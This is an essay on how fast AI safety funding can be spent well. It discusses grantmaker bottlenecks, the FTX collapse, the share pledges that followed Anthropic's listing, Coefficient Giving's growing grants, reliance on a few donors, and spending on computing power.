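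*80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a Forum post, complains that appeals for talent don't match what applicants experience. The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board replied, much as the organisation had in 2018, that applicants often lack the skills a job requires and that organisations may lack the management capacity to absorb more people. The critic then asked why more money wasn't going into middle management, onboarding and training. During the COVID pandemic, technology companies that urgently needed staff hired quickly and trained people who were not perfect fits. Organisations that think they have five or ten years to deal with an urgent problem might be expected to do the same.

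The comparison with technology companies is imperfect. Another commenter noted that Google had nearly 50,000 employees in 2013, and a company of that size can take more risks on each hire than an organisation of 20. Training also takes up the time of senior people, who are already scarce, so at first it reduces how much research they do.

But the critic is right about where extra money would help most. If supervision is the limit, recruiting more applicants does little, while helping each senior researcher support a fourth junior raises growth from 37.5 to 50 per cent in the example. The most obvious way to do this is to hire research managers. Zurek reports that they are particularly hard to find but don't have to be great researchers themselves. Employers could therefore recruit some of them from outside the small group of senior researchers, if they are willing to hire people who learned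 to manage elsewhere.

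## How fast AI safety can spend new money well

AI safety has far more money than it used to. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (August 2026) reports that donors gave the field about $9 million in 2017. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. How much good this money does depends on whether grantmakers can find enough worthwhile projects and how fast those projects can grow.

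### The funding overhang and FTX

In 2021 Benjamin Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, up from about $10 billion in 2015. They were giving away roughly $420 million a year, or 0.9 per cent of the total. The $420 million figure dated from early 2020, so the true share may have been higher. At a meeting of the movement's leaders in 2020, the median view was that donors should give 3 per cent a year, which would have been almost $1.4 billion of the $46 billion.

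Todd called the surplus a funding overhang, meaning money that donors have committed but cannot yet spend well for lack of people and projects. He illustrated it with "semi-made-up numbers". In his example, the movement has 2,500 people and $10 billion in 2015. Donors employ 30 per cent of the people at $100,000 each, which costs $75 million a year. The capital earns 2 per cent, or $200 million, which leaves a surplus of $125 million. By 2021 there are 7,500 people and $50 billion, so salaries cost $225 million, income is $1 billion, and the surplus is $775 million. The money has grown fivefold and the number of people threefold, but the surplus has grown about sixfold.

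About $39 billion of the $46 billion came from two sources. One was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which provides most of Coefficient Giving's money. The other was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which Todd warned could easily lose 80 per cent of its value and which went bankrupt in November 2022.

The FTX Future Fund had started making large grants only months before FTX collapsed, and some people had left their jobs to found AI safety organisations. After the collapse, they had to compete for roughly as much money as had been available before FTX, so the bar for getting a grant rose. A Forum commenter later guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made career decisions that seemed sensible at the time but regrettable once the money was gone. Founders need to know that funding will last for years, so the amount a field can safely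 take in depends on how reliable the money is as well as how much is available.

### What Anthropic's listing could bring

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the donations that could follow. The table shows them all at the offer price, so some estimates based on a higher price have been scaled down.

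| Source | Value at $83 a share | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable, with recipients undecided; shares locked for up to a year |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company | $70 billion | No timetable for giving |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | Mostly locked until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of employees' pledges | $46 billion | Depends on employees' pledges |

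The total is about $250 billion, and every $10 change in the share price changes it by about $30 billion.

Most of this money may never go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities in fields from global health to animal welfare also hope for a share. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), Anthropic suggested AI's effects on the labour market as one use for its fund, and said that much of its AI safety work would continue inside the company.

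Ransohoff forecasts that giving linked to AI companies will be $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. If AI safety received 5 per cent of that, it would have another $1.9 billion to $5 billion a year. 80,000 Hours' best guess is that philanthropists had given it less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026. In September, Stan (2026) wrote in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of money depended on two stock-market listings. Anthropic's has now gone ahead, but its founders and staff still can't sell most of their shares.

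### Are there too few grantmakers?

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, believes the field will struggle to use this money because it has so few grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), he wrote that when his organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have directed usually sits in an account for another year.

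Julian Hazell estimated, in 20 minutes and with little confidence, that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If he is right, $1 billion a year means $17 million to $33 million per grantmaker, and $5 billion would mean $83 million to $167 million. Muehlhauser expects a new recruit to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At $100 million each, 50 people could give away $5 billion a year, so the money could go out even if the number of grantmakers barely grew, though it is harder to tell whether it would go to good projects.

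Some of the best evidence comes from Coefficient Giving itself. Jake Mendel's *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking* (2025) reported that its technical AI safety team tripled in a year and that the team's grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. The team thought "the distribution of impact per dollar" had "stayed about the same". This suggests it was not running out of good projects at $40 million, because the extra $100 million would then probably have gone to worse ones.

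Mendel's explanation is that grantmakers help create proposals as well as judge them. Researcher Jason Gross once asked him for $10,000 of computing time. Mendel encouraged bigger plans, which led to a $1 million grant and eventually to Theorem, a company that works on mathematically proving that software behaves as intended. A colleague added that new grantmakers bring knowledge of new areas, and that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and worse grants for theoretical work and for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.

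The figures have serious limits. The team was judging its own grants, many of them too recent to have produced results, and Mendel doesn't explain how it compared them. Staff and spending rose together, which makes it hard to tell how much each new grantmaker contributed. The team still had only three grant investigators. Mendel and Muehlhauser were both recruiting. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and used to employ the author of its review. These people know the subject better than most outsiders, but they all have reasons to make grantmaking sound important.

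If each grantmaker is worth so much, Coefficient Giving has a reason to accept weaker candidates. Mendel said that it would lower its hiring bar slightly, but that lowering it a lot would have "diffuse long-term negative effects". He admitted that this might be the wrong trade-off.

In the comments under Muehlhauser's post, Marcus Abramovitch questioned whether there was a shortage of grantmakers. He assumed that the number of people in AI safety had grown from about 1,100 in the 2025 count to 1,400, and that there were 50 grantmakers. That would be 28 workers per grantmaker. If the average organisation had ten people, each grantmaker would handle only about three organisations, and many of the grants would be renewals. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that it made more sense to count the people who could work on AI safety if somebody funded them. Abramovitch answered that this could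 include nearly everyone, and that a surplus of money might be a reason for grantmakers to leave and run projects themselves.

The ratio doesn't measure how many good projects lack funding, so it can't settle this. But Abramovitch's point about founders is reasonable. Another commenter, who had worked on starting new organisations, thought it was usually better to found one yourself than to persuade others to found two. Muehlhauser accepted that founders were scarce too, but said grantmakers could find more by spending more time looking.

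### Larger grants and faster decisions

By September 2026 Coefficient Giving had shown that it could give away much more without a matching increase in staff. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. These totals cover a wider portfolio than that of Mendel's team.

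Coefficient Giving did this partly by making decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It took 12 days from its first conversation with the founder to approve $10 million for an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Grants have also become larger. The biggest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

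Coefficient Giving still describes staff time as the main limit on its impact. This can be true even though its spending has risen quickly, because large grants to familiar organisations take little staff time per dollar. It takes far longer to spot a gap, design a project to fill it and recruit a founder. If those new projects are much better, a shortage of grantmakers can greatly reduce impact even if little money goes unspent.

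Larger grants also leave more of the spending decisions and work to the organisations that receive them. One billion dollars is about $700,000 for each of Abramovitch's 1,400 workers, many of whom have jobs at companies and don't need grants. Some of the money will be spent over several years. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended over $70 million for the research lab Redwood Research over two years, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, over three. But if the field received $1 billion every year and each employee cost $250,000 (an invented figure), it could employ 4,000 people, and it would struggle to supervise so many newcomers.

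### The five organisations that could use $10 million

On 17 May 2026 the writer Scott Alexander replied to Muehlhauser's post by naming five organisations he thought could each absorb another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The first three study or test AI systems, MATS trains researchers, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI. Alexander expected the extra money to do more good than harm, even under Coefficient Giving's worldview. He compiled the list quickly, as a proof of concept.

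Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him. They investigate for a month or two and then distribute millions of dollars, largely using common sense about which organisations seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if good grantmaking is much harder than that, the Fund may be doing harm and should stop.

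Muehlhauser replied the next day, without discussing the five organisations individually. He gave four reasons why an organisation might lack money even when Coefficient Giving thinks it is doing well:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from other sources is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and staff can't recheck every organisation every few months.
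- It is in a queue that staff won't reach soon.

Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

Alexander and Muehlhauser were partly using different standards. Suppose Coefficient Giving requires five units of good per dollar, and one of these organisations would do two units per dollar with its next $10 million. The organisation can absorb the money by Alexander's standard but not by Muehlhauser's, even though they agree on all the facts.

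The last two reasons are more of a concession to Alexander, because they cover grants that might meet the higher bar if somebody had time to check. If a $10 million grant to each of the five met the bar, a few weeks of work could direct $50 million, which is within the range that Muehlhauser expects from a new grantmaker's first year. Muehlhauser argues that his team would use most of its new staff to develop strategy and create organisations, whereas, as far as he knew, the Survival and Flourishing Fund almost always chooses among applications. He didn't estimate how much better the new organisations would be.

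A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less thoroughly instead of hiring more people. The answer depends on whether money or time is scarcer. Suppose four weeks of investigation leads to a $1 million grant that does ten units of good on average, while two weeks leads to one that does seven. A funder with only $1 million should spend the four weeks. A funder with plenty of money and many proposals should spend two weeks on each, because it can make two grants in four weeks and do 14 units of good. Hazell replied to Buhl in June that AI safety funders had become less demanding about rigour over the past year, and the changes Coefficient Giving announced in September fit that description.

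Quick decisions can let through grants that do harm. One commenter thought that Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. In the example above, enough such mistakes could bring the average for quick grants below five units, which would make the slower method better.

Funders can also get help from people who don't want to become full-time grantmakers. Another commenter said that part-time outside reviewers were the standard way to ease such bottlenecks. A reader of Mendel's post had approached about ten potential grantmakers, many of whom wanted to keep their current jobs but would be interested in regranting, in which a funder gives trusted people their own budgets to distribute. The FTX Future Fund did this in 2022. Young (2026) suspected that a similarly "freewheeling" period had returned, and asked, *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around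 FTX regranting?*

### Depending on a few donors

Coefficient Giving provided well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety through 2024, according to an estimate that 80,000 Hours cites. Its grantmakers depend on donors. When Good Ventures stopped funding some of the areas they covered, they could no longer use its money to support even promising projects there.

More donors would help. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in a public discussion in July that he didn't expect Coefficient Giving to be overwhelmingly dominant. Lightcone Commons, a new platform, lets funders use the same evaluators and split the cost of grants without committing money in advance, which makes it easier for donors with no staff to contribute. But if most donors follow the same few evaluators, the field will have more sources of money without much more variety in who decides which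 grants to fund.

Many of the new donors would also lose their money at the same time if AI companies crashed. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, also had a lot invested in AI. Chen asked how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft reported that Claude put the chance at 10 per cent, and said their own guess would be higher if anything. Another response was that AI safety funding might matter much less after a crash, presumably because AI progress would have slowed. A crash would still hurt people who had just left other jobs to work in the field.

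Donors also influence what the field studies. Several Forum commenters worried that Anthropic's staff would favour donating to technical research compatible with the company's approach, and neglect political campaigns to slow or stop AI development. *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a Forethought podcast episode with Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, partly answers this concern by arguing that wealthy donors should consider letting others direct much of their giving. Delegating only helps if the people chosen have different views from the donors.

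Employees may put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity while the donor decides where to give it. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money could stay there for years. Adam Nash, who runs one provider, expects younger donors to give faster, though his company benefits when they open accounts. Coefficient Giving argues that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. But a fund that sells its AI shares soon after receiving them protects the money from a crash, and can then promise an organisation several years of support. The main danger is that donors leave the money there because nobody has helped them decide what to do with it.

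### Spending on computing power and AI labour

AI safety could spend large sums on computing power without hiring many more people. Coefficient Giving now encourages the organisations it funds to consider larger computing budgets. An extra $1 million a year for each of the roughly 600 technical workers in the 2025 count would total $600 million a year. Some researchers could do much better experiments with that money, while others, such as those who work mainly on theory, might have little use for it. People must also choose the experiments and interpret the results, so the value of each extra dollar would eventually fall unless AI could do this work too.

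MacAskill and Taylor discuss spending philanthropic money on AI labour during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI would improve extremely quickly. Donors could then pay for AI systems to do research that now requires people, so hiring and supervision would limit growth less. This would also be a reason to save some money until AI labour becomes more useful. But if the most important safety work has to happen before then, the saved money would come too late to help with it.
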